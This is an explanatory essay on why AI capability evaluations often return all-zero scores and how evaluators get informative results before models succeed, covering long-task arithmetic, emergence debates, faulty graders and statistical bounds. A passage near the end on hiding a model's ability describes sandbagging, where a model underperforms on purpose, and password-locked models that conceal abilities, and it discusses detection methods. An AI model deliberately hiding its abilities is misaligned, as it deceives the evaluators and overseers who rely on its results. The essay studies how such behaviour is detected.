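# The measuring-zero problem in AI capability evaluations: getting informative results before models succeed

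## What is the measuring-zero problem?

The measuring-zero problem arises when an evaluation of AI models is so hard that every model fails every task. Evaluators then learn very little except that the tasks are too hard for today's models, because a model that came within one step of finishing gets the same zero as one that made no progress. Test designers call the general phenomenon a floor effect, which occurs when a test is so hard that test takers of different ability all get the lowest score. A related term is insufficient resolution, where resolution means the smallest difference in success probability that an evaluation can detect.

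A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email even if it refuses almost every request for one. The evaluation consists of tasks, such as solving a maths problem, repairing a fault in a piece of software or preparing a set of accounts. A run is one attempt by a model at one task, and may last a few seconds or several hours. A grader then checks the result. The grader can be a program that compares the answer with a stored one, a person with a marking scheme, or a second AI model. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks and grading rules that different groups can apply to different models.

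Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore often run a model several times on each task and report the success rate, the share of runs that complete the task. This estimates the true success rate, which is the probability that any given run will succeed. Many benchmarks use an all-or-nothing score, which is 1 for a fully completed task and 0 for anything less. The alternative is partial credit, a score that increases with how much of the task is done correctly.

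### Three models with one score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether AI models can break into computer networks. She sets up five practice networks, hides a secret file in each, and gives three models ten runs at every network. A run succeeds if the model reports what is in the file. These are her (invented) results:

| Model | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
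| A | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| B | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| C | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The three models differ considerably in how far they get. Model A never gets past the first login page. Model B usually gets into one machine and no further, but reaches the file in about one run in a thousand. Model C regularly reaches the right machine but nearly always fails at the last step, succeeding in one run in a hundred. With only 50 runs per model, the table of zeros is still the most likely outcome. Model C has a 61% chance of scoring zero (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605) and Model B has a 95% chance, so the evaluator will see three rows of zeros about 58% of the time.

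When every model scores zero, an evaluator cannot tell which model is better, let alone by how much. Benchmark scores are a crude measure even when models score above zero. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that they support claims about order far better than claims about size. Someone who gets six answers out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better.

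She cannot see a trend either. If B and C are successive releases from one company, six months apart, the true success rate rose tenfold in that time, but her chart of the scores is flat at zero.

The most serious loss is early warning. If the next release, Model D, brings another tenfold rise in the success rate, it will succeed in one run in ten, or about five of its 50 runs. Anyone who can use it and is willing to try a few dozen times will probably get into one of these networks. The evaluator's records before Model D would be the same if progress had stopped at Model C.

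### Why zeros are common

Scores of zero on a maths benchmark are a nuisance that another year or two of progress will probably fix. They are more awkward for people who evaluate models for safety, because these evaluators test for abilities they hope are absent. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, for example, covers tests of the company's own model in areas where Meta sees a risk of catastrophe, including chemical and biological threats and cybersecurity. Failure is the desired result in such tests, so safer models score closer to zero, where scores are least informative.

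Safety evaluators also need advance warning. A company that learns its next model could help someone make a weapon needs time to build filters, tighten its security and perhaps hold back the release. A government that wants to pass a law needs even longer. If scores on a test rise above zero only once a model has the ability, the warning comes when these preparations should already be complete. A zero may be all a company needs to decide about its current model, provided the evaluators made enough runs and elicited the model's best performance, but it doesn't help the company decide about the next one.

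Some zeros result from how people make benchmarks. A test on which the best models already score 95% has little further use, so benchmark makers often try candidate questions on current models and discard the ones the models answer correctly. Low scores at launch therefore reflect both this selection and the models' abilities. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the broader point that people design and use benchmarks according to what distinguishes the current and near-future leading models from one another. But discarding every question that any model can answer removes the questions that would have distinguished them.

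When a benchmark keeps only questions that a model failed, a small first rise in that model's score above zero can be due to chance. For example, a model that answers a question correctly one time in five has an 80% chance of failing it on a single try, in which case the question stays in the benchmark. When somebody runs the same model on the finished benchmark, it may answer that question correctly and score above zero even though it has not improved.

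### Two benchmarks that began at the floor

When ZeroBench, a set of 100 questions about images, appeared in early 2025, models scored zero on it. It was designed to leave room for improvement, because the best scores on many popular tests of visual understanding were rising every month and those tests were becoming less useful. Each ZeroBench question requires several steps of careful looking and calculation. In one, the model sees a menu and must work out the total price, in Hong Kong dollars, of ordering one of each item, ignoring any deals. In another, it sees gym weights and must count the dumbbells, add up the weight of those between 5 and 15 pounds, count the kettlebells, and add up their weight. The answer is the sum of those four numbers, so miscounting a single dumbbell is enough to make it wrong.

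The benchmark's makers tested 20 models at launch. Each model had one attempt per question, with the randomness in its choice of words switched off, and all 20 scored 0%. The score therefore could not distinguish o1, then one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models, from Claude 3 Haiku, a much smaller and cheaper model from Anthropic.

Next the makers switched the randomness on and gave 19 of the models five attempts at each question, counting a question as solved if any of the five answers was right. This measure is called pass@5, where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Scores ranged from 0% to 7%, and most models solved between one and three questions. When the makers required all five answers to be right, every model scored 0% again, because none could solve even one question consistently.

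A handful of successes is also a poor basis for a ranking, and here the makers had prepared something better. They had written 334 subquestions, each covering one step on the way to a main answer: how many items are on the menu, or what item 23 costs. These are a good deal easier, and on them the models came apart. A selection of the launch results, in per cent:

| Model | Main questions, one attempt | Main questions, any of five right | Main questions, all five right | Subquestions, one attempt |
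|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 0 | 21.2 |
| Gemini 2 Flash Thinking | 0 | 7 | 0 | 19.7 |
| Pixtral | 0 | 3 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.1 |
| Reka Edge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.4 |

The second and fourth columns of figures rank the models differently. Pixtral solved three main questions in five attempts and GPT-4o only one, yet GPT-4o answered 71 subquestions and Pixtral 49. The subquestion results are more reliable here because there are many more successes to count. But when a model gets about a fifth of 334 questions right, chance alone moves its score by roughly two percentage points, so o1, with 68 correct answers, and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking, with 67, are effectively tied. The subquestion results do show that the models at the top of the list are better than those at the bottom, which the main-question results could not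 show.

Models soon began to answer the main questions. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3. The announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports ZeroBench scores for five recent models, counting a question as solved if any of five attempts is correct. The scores ranged from 17% to 23%, compared with 0% to 7% when the benchmark launched. The same models scored 34% to 46% when they could run Python code, but the scores without code are the fairer comparison with the launch results. In about a year and a half, a benchmark on which every model had scored zero became an ordinary hard one, and the speed of that change could not be predicted from the uniform zero at launch.

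*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent case with much larger tasks. It collects projects that professionals in 55 fields had already completed at work, many of which had taken them days or weeks. The AI model works as an agent through a program called a harness, which lets it run commands, edit files and use ordinary desktop software for up to five hours per run. Scripts score the result from 0 to 1, and only a full score counts as a pass. The researchers sorted the public tasks into three tiers, and the hardest tier has 38 tasks.

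In one comparison, 14 models ran in the same harness, so that any difference in the scores would come from the models. On the easiest tier, GPT-5.5 passed 35.8% of the tasks and Grok 4.3 passed 6.7%, a gap too large to put down to chance. On the hardest tier, all 14 models passed 0%.

Sun and colleagues also tested 15 pairings of a model with a harness. On the 38 tasks in the hardest tier, four pairings passed one task each (2.6%) and the other 11 passed none. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness was among those 11, even though it had the highest pass rate across all three tiers, at 24.0%. The same model in a harness called Droid passed one of the hardest tasks but had a lower overall pass rate, at 19.1%. Ranking by the hardest tier alone would put the Droid pairing ahead because of that one task. With one run per task, the smallest possible difference between two pairings is one task.

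The mean scores with partial credit were more informative. For the 14 models in the common harness, they ranged from 1.3 to 10.9 out of 100 on the hardest tier. Where Sun and colleagues repeated the runs, these scores typically varied by a point or two, so the highest and lowest scores differ by more than noise, but scores close together may not. Repeating runs is expensive, since one pass through the 38 tasks cost $170 for GPT-5.5 in Codex, with 111 hours of running time, and $840 for Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code.

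These zeros, too, are partly by design. Sun and colleagues describe the hardest tier as the workflows on which most agents have a pass rate of 0%. They keep it as long-term headroom and advise against using it in routine testing. Overall results have improved since June. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard for the original version, which covers 147 public tasks, with a pass rate of 38.2%, compared with 24.0% for the best result at launch. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the leaderboard for the revised version, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, with 45.9%, but the tasks changed and now number 122, so this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Both leaderboards rank models by their pass rate over all tasks together, so it is unclear how much results have improved on the hardest tier, and some agents may still score zero there.

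When every model scores zero on a task, evaluators can give partial credit, score milestones, sample many attempts, measure the probability a model assigns to a correct answer, use easier versions of the task, or add hints or otherwise change the prompt. Each method can produce a score above zero before any model fully succeeds, but it is harder to establish whether that score predicts when models will fully succeed.

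## Why do scores stay at zero while models improve?

Breaking into a network or finishing a week-long project takes many steps, and an attempt usually fails if any step goes wrong. A model can therefore get much better at every step and still almost never finish the task.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task has L steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, regardless of what happened on the others. It gets the first two right with probability p × p, the first three with probability p × p × p, and all of them with probability p^L. For a 20-step task this gives:

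| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps | Chance that ten runs all fail | Average steps completed before the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 99% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 89% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 12% | 27% | 7.9 |
| 95% | 36% | 1% | 12.2 |
| 99% | 82% | under 0.1% | 18.0 |

An evaluator who makes ten runs will probably record no successes at either 70% or 80% step accuracy, although the success rate is 14 times higher at 80%. Raising step accuracy from 90% to 99% is a slightly smaller gain, but it adds 70 percentage points to the success rate. The last column rises steadily from top to bottom, but an all-or-nothing score doesn't reflect that rise.

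The invented models in the first section fit this pattern. If each practice network took 20 steps, Models B, C and D would have step accuracies of 71%, 79% and 89%, so a gain of only eight to ten percentage points in step accuracy would raise the success rate tenfold.

Solving the formula for length gives the longest task a model can complete with success rate s. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives this length H as approximately ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the model's step accuracy. With s at 50%, a model with 90% step accuracy can manage about 7 steps, one with 99% about 69, and one with 99.9% about 693. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the feasible task about ten times longer, even though 99% and 99.9% look almost the same on a short test.

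Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in one go while staying at least 80% accurate. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If errors are independent, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in 1,900, so their per-step accuracies were about 99.99% and 99.95%. On a task of 5,000 steps, GPT-5 would succeed about 60% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet less than 10%.

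### Mistakes that models repair and mistakes that spread

The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that a model never repairs a mistake. Real models break both assumptions.

A score can rise from zero even if the model makes as many mistakes as before, provided it gets better at fixing them. If a model with 80% step accuracy notices and fixes half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy is 90%, and it completes the 20-step task 12% of the time instead of 1.2%. If it fixes three quarters of them, it succeeds 36% of the time. There is some evidence that models have improved in this way. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read 31 failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 and 32 runs by a newer model. The newer model was much better at adapting to its mistakes, while GPT-4 tended to repeat the action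 that had failed.

Mistakes can also make later steps harder, which keeps scores at zero for longer. To study this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each paired with a whole number. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per step would not have reached that failure rate until turn 69.

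The researchers then edited each model's record of earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Such training also helped within a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, the version trained to reason first, managed over 100. On a 50-step task, that change in training would look like a jump from failure to success.

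Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine older models on four kinds of artificial task with up to 32 steps. A curve of the form p^L, which assumes the same accuracy p at each of L steps, fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. The formula is therefore a reasonable first approximation, but it failed badly in some cases. In one task, the model had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B finished every chain of two or four links, 87% of the chains of eight and only 13% of the chains of sixteen. Based on its result at eight links, constant step accuracy would imply about 76% at sixteen. Across all long runs, mean step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, and models rarely recovered from a first error.

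Making a task longer can lower accuracy even on its opening steps. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) reports four experiments in which two open reasoning models did the same task at two lengths. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared, and much of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. An evaluator who measures step accuracy on a short task and raises it to the power of L may therefore overestimate the success rate on a long one.

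Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applies the constant-error model to time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. If the error rate per minute of human work is constant, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons that were a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% ones, so success declines more gradually with task length than a constant error rate would imply.

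Ruiqi Zhao proves that such a curve cannot show that models make fewer errors as a task goes on, because averaging over easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose a model has 99% step accuracy on half of a benchmark's tasks and 80% on the other half. If every task has 20 steps, the model passes 41% of them, while a model with 89.5% step accuracy on every task, the same average, would pass only 11%. Scores on a benchmark with tasks of mixed difficulty therefore rise above zero earlier and climb more gently. Scores jump most sharply on benchmarks whose tasks are about equally hard, and a benchmark becomes more like that when its makers discard every question that a current model can answer.

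### A pass mark on a hidden quality

Some tasks, whatever their length, produce zeros because the grader records only whether a result reaches a pass mark, even though the quality it measures, such as the speed of a program or the accuracy of a forecast, varies continuously.

Suppose a grader marks programs out of 100 and passes those that score above 80. Each model's marks vary from run to run in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, so about two thirds of its runs land within five marks of its average. Five successive models average 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. Their pass rates are effectively zero, 0.003%, 2.3%, 50% and 98%. Each model averages ten marks more than the one before, but the pass rate stays near zero for the first three models and then jumps.

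*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhilin Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the general case as A = P(Z > τ), where A is the reported score, Z is the hidden quality and τ is the pass mark. Z can improve smoothly while A changes abruptly.

Extra runs help less here than on a long task. A model with 80% step accuracy completes 20 steps about once in 87 runs, so an evaluator who keeps running it will eventually see a success. PassUntil relies on this, sampling heavily to detect very rare successes. The model that averages 50 marks would need about a billion runs to pass once, so an evaluator would learn far more from its marks than from extra runs.

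Multiple-choice questions also have a pass mark. A model assigns a probability to each option and scores a point if the correct option has the highest probability. On a question with two options, the probability a model assigns to the correct answer can rise from 10% to 49% without changing its score, but at 51% the model gets the full point.

### Does the scoring create the jumps?

Sudden jumps became a research topic of their own after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On this account, nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, gives three-digit addition as a striking example. A model with 6 billion parameters (the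 numbers adjusted during training) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. Others had already noticed that giving partial credit smoothed some of the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues turned this observation into a mathematical model and tested its predictions. In their model, the chance of getting each token (a short piece of text) right rises smoothly with model size, and the chance of getting an answer of L tokens exactly right is roughly that chance to the power of L. They acknowledge that this is an approximation because errors on different tokens are not independent.

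The researchers tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When the researchers counted only exactly correct answers, scores on four- and five-digit answers stayed low and then jumped at the largest size. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer. On this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size.

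Next they kept the all-or-nothing score but added more questions, in case some of the zeros were due to having too few. Every model, including the smallest, then scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks on which other researchers had reported emergent abilities. Over 92% of the reported cases used one of two metrics, exact match with a target answer or the all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common the two metrics are among all the results. In a more direct test, the researchers took multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models seemed to jump and rescored the models' stored outputs with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model assigns.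 The jumps disappeared. Finally, they produced jumps on purpose by training image-recognition networks of different sizes and giving credit only when a network classified a whole set of handwritten digits correctly. The same networks' accuracy on single digits rose smoothly with size.

Berti and colleagues are not fully persuaded. They point out that token edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 is only one token away from the right answer but wrong by 7,000. They also object that the charts from the larger tests use a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. The second objection matters in practice because a steep rise, even a predictable one, still takes a model from nearly useless to reliable within one increase in size. But the larger tests do establish that the small models were not at zero,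 so an evaluator with enough questions could have seen the rise coming.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue only that some reported jumps are products of the analysis. They say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that survive finer scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, report some that do seem to survive. They compared models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in its training text, instead of by size. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 datasets. For the three main models, they also tested versions saved at regular intervals during training.

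On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are sets of multiple-choice exam questions in English and Chinese, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The threshold was about the same for models of different sizes.

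Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they argue that this is misleading because a model can improve its score without learning anything about the questions. On a question with four options, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and switching to 25% on each option lowers it to 0.75. Only a score below 0.75 beats guessing, and the models did not achieve that until the loss passed the threshold. They suspect the same problem in the LaMDA result, where they say only the largest model beat guessing.

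This is good but limited evidence against the view that a continuous metric always reveals gradual progress. Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve more than a sudden jump. They did not apply the continuous measures to GSM8K, where problems take several steps and the p^L formula could explain the flat stretch. On MMLU, a model has to know the subject and answer in the required multiple-choice format. A model that has not learned the format will look as if it is guessing, however much it knows.

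Researchers usually train one model at each size, but the result depends partly on a random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues studied this effect by training 200 small models at each size on addition and 250 on a counting task, changing only the seed. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

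At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of models that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one of models that had not. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained one model per size could see a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds.

The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous error score, based on how badly each model did on its worst token in each answer. Clusters also appeared on MMLU. The researchers made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, randomly reset each copy's final layers, and retrained it on a mixture of news text and exam questions. With 5% exam questions, nearly all copies scored close to 0% because they did not produce valid answers. With 10%, one group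 stayed near 0% and another reached 25% or more, and a statistical test on the continuous loss rejected the hypothesis that the copies formed a single cluster (p < 0.001). With more than 20%, all copies scored around the level of guessing or better.

These models are small, and resetting a few layers only roughly approximates training a large model from scratch. Still, the result explains how both sides of the dispute can have good evidence. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang that compared thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found only gradual curves. If each model either has a skill or lacks it, and the share that have it rises slowly with size, the average over thousands of models will also rise gradually. A company that trains one very large model sees only one of those outcomes, and the jump in that model's ability is real.

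### Which zeros hide gradual progress?

The p^L formula uses the same probability of success for every step. When the probabilities differ, the overall success rate is their product, and two models with the same overall rate can have very different prospects.

Suppose one model gets each of 20 steps right 70% of the time. Another gets 19 of them right 99% of the time but manages the remaining step, such as finding a flaw in unfamiliar software, only once in a thousand tries. Both complete the task in about 0.08% of runs, so an evaluator will almost certainly see only zeros from either. General improvement will raise the first model's success rate along the curve in the table. For the second, improvement on the 19 easy steps would barely help, since even perfect accuracy on them would leave the success rate at 0.1%. But if its success on the hard step rises to 10%, it will complete the task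 about 8% of the time, and if a new release gets that step right 99% of the time too, the success rate will jump to 82%.

Models are most likely to be improving gradually despite a zero score when they already complete every step some of the time, or when the grader applies a pass mark to something measurable, such as speed. ZeroBench was probably an example at its launch, since models were already answering some of its subquestions. Gradual progress is less safe to assume when no model has ever completed an essential step, or when results on that step stay at chance even under a continuous measure. There may sometimes be no progress. In the addition experiments of Zhao, Qin and colleagues, single-layer networks were perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but they never learned to handle longer numbers, however wide the networks were.

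A network may still be changing while its score on a single skill stays flat. Zhilin Zhao describes tasks on which a network builds up many weak statistical clues during training before its accuracy visibly improves. To detect this progress, researchers may have to measure what happens inside the network as well as score its answers.

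## What does a score of zero show?

A score of zero may have nothing to do with the model's ability. If the task has no solution, or the grader rejects the right answer, even a perfect model would score zero. Once an evaluator has ruled out such causes, a zero puts an upper bound on the model's plausible success rate, but after only a few runs that bound is still high.

### Is the zero about the model?

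METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, divides the causes of failure into spurious and real bottlenecks. A spurious bottleneck has little to do with ability, and an easy fix, such as correcting a bug or a small amount of extra training, would remove it and help on nearly every task. Examples include software that cuts off the end of the instructions and a model's refusal to try. A real bottleneck has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR also recognises tradeoffs, where a fix for one task would worsen performance on others. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of time on a long task, but telling it to check less would cause mistakes elsewhere.

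Evaluators should fix spurious failures even during the final test, by rerunning the task or counting the run as a success, because anyone who uses or steals the model could fix them too. They should work on real bottlenecks using a separate set of practice tasks, and any that remain count against the model in the final test. METR based these categories on informed guesses from experience and had not tested them experimentally.

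The most common causes of a false zero each have a check:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The task has no solution, or has broken since its release | Run a known correct solution in the same environment |
| The grader rejects correct answers | Read the failed runs, and have someone who has never seen the official solution do the task |
| A tool or file is missing | Have a capable person or model do the task with exactly the same tools |
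| The time or token budget is too small | Record how each run ended, and repeat some runs with a much larger budget |
| The model refuses | Look for refusals in the failed runs, and try a harmless task that needs the same skill |
| The model underperforms on purpose | Compare its results on equally hard tasks that it has no reason to fail |

### Broken tasks and faulty graders

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the rule of thumb that if a current leading model fails a task in all of 100 runs, the task is probably broken. It recommends writing a reference solution for every task, a known correct answer that the grader must accept. Passing this check shows that the task is possible and that the grader can recognise at least one correct answer.

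Checking tasks only once, at launch, is not enough, because they can break later. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. People and AI models had reviewed the tasks before release, yet 28 tasks needed repair. Twelve had broken because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. Rerunning the reference solution exposes this kind of fault.

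In 16 of the 28 tasks, the grader did not match the instructions (some tasks had more than one fault). One task asked for a faster database query, and the grader failed any solution that changed even one byte of the database file, which the instructions did not mention. Five tasks of this kind had pass rates of at most 15% before the repairs and above 50% afterwards. Agents had often produced valid solutions that the grader did not recognise. The two weakest of the 19 agents scored slightly lower overall after the repairs.

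A reference solution can pass even when the grader is unfair, because people often write the grader with that solution in mind. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming task whose instructions were to fall back on the name of a folder. Two AI agents did so and returned "Sample.app", but the grader required "Sample" because the reference solution removed the ending, a step missing from the instructions. To catch such cases, the researchers gave each rewritten instruction to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, and kept the new wording only if that engineer's program passed the hidden tests. They also confirmed that an empty answer failed every task.

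In all, they repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro:

| Main fault | Tasks | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| The grading software or environment decides the result | 247 | Correct solutions fail |
| The tests require something the instructions never state | 141 | Correct solutions fail |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Correct solutions fail |
| The tests miss part of the work | 34 | Incomplete solutions pass |
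| The instructions give away part of the solution | 22 | The task becomes too easy |
| Other | 21 | Varies |

These counts overstate the number of false zeros. In 223 of the 247 tasks in the first row, the engineers changed only the grading files, often to stop the grader from running thousands of irrelevant tests that could crash or time out. Many correct solutions presumably passed even before these changes.

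Larger counts exist but are less certain. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) covers 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reports major issues in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was 13.2% in mathematics and 42.2% in safety and alignment, where zeros matter most. But automated auditors raise false alarms. When Buchanan and colleagues compared their own system's flags with the final list of repairs to Terminal-Bench, only 57% of the flagged tasks were on the list.

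Audits of failed runs give a more direct estimate. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) had AI judges and people review the recorded actions and screenshots from 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. In 16 runs, the agent had done the task and the grader was wrong. In another seven, the task was impossible, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery. These 23 runs make up 15.3% of the failures, with a 95% interval of 10% to 22%. The rate varied from none of 24 runs on one benchmark to more than a fifth on two others.

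That percentage doesn't apply to a benchmark on which every model scores zero. A grader can wrongly reject an answer only if the answer is correct, so if models really cannot do the tasks, faulty graders will cause few false zeros. The percentage does show that graders may have marked a few unexpected successes as failures, and when every score is zero, even one success would change the result.

Graders of the newest benchmarks have similar faults. *Veritas* (2026) reports that on MCP-Atlas, where an AI model judges the answers, the judge rejected a correct paraphrase in 47 of 500 tasks and gave different verdicts on identical input in 72. It also reports that 27 of the 82 graders it examined from *Agents' Last Exam* either accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. Some of that benchmark's zeros, and some of its passes, may therefore be false.

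A transcript is the full record of a run, including the model's reasoning, its actions and its tools' responses. Reading transcripts is slow, but it can reveal several kinds of false zero at once. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives software bugs as one reason why a pass rate is not enough, because agent evaluations depend on many pieces of software that can fail. Anthropic describes a benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. A researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results that could not be reproduced exactly. After the team fixed these faults and used a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

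### Tools, time and willingness

A reference solution shows that a task is possible, but not that it is possible with the model's tools and in the time allowed. For instance, a website may block automated visitors but let a human tester through. The best check is to have a capable person attempt the task under the same restrictions as the model. It also helps to test the model on easier tasks in the same environment, because if it fails even those, the set-up is probably at fault.

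Time limits caused a large share of the failures on Terminal-Bench. Over half of the failed runs on the repaired version timed out, ranging from 18% in one harness to 68% in another. Buchanan and colleagues then gave some agents up to 32 times as long. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in a simpler one called Terminus-2. Most of that gap disappeared with the longer limit, so it had been mainly a difference in speed. Few runs still timed out, except those of the smallest models, so the tasks that remained unsolved were better evidence of what the agents could not do.

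The same check can also rule out the time limit as the main cause of failure. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) ran a coding agent based on Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, thousands of times. The time limit stopped only 0.4% of the unsuccessful runs. In 93% of them, the agent submitted a finished code change that failed the tests.

Refusals are usually easy to spot in a transcript, but partial refusals are less obvious. A model may complete the first part of a task and suggest that someone else do the rest, or describe a solution without carrying it out. METR treats both as spurious failures, since a little more training would probably remove them. To reduce refusals, evaluators can change the prompt or test a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse.

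Deliberate underperformance, also called sandbagging, is harder to detect because the transcript may show what looks like an honest mistake. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) tests for it by comparing a model's accuracy on hazardous questions with its accuracy on harmless control questions, with and without telling the model about the evaluation. A model that does well on the controls and badly on equally difficult hazardous questions may be underperforming on purpose. This comparison is of little use when the real task is too hard for the model, because an honest model will also score zero on controls of the same difficulty.

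Another approach is to test the evaluators. Someone trains a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, and the evaluators try to recover it without the password. Their zeros on other models deserve less trust if they fail. Success shows only that they can recover an ability hidden in this way, and a model might hide one differently.

### How high could the true success rate be?

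Suppose the checks find nothing wrong and the model has failed every one of n independent runs. If its true success rate is p, the probability of n failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

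| Runs, all failures | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

The limit is the highest success rate reasonably compatible with the results. The true rate may be far lower, or exactly zero. In the invented example from the first section, 50 failures would rule out Model D's success rate of 10%, but not Model C's 1% or Model B's 0.1%.

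Detecting or ruling out a low rate takes many runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same formula to tests that try to provoke harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper limit on its true rate is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the limit is 0.14%. If the true rate were one in a thousand, a test with 313 prompts would find no harmful answers 73% of the time, and it would take about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

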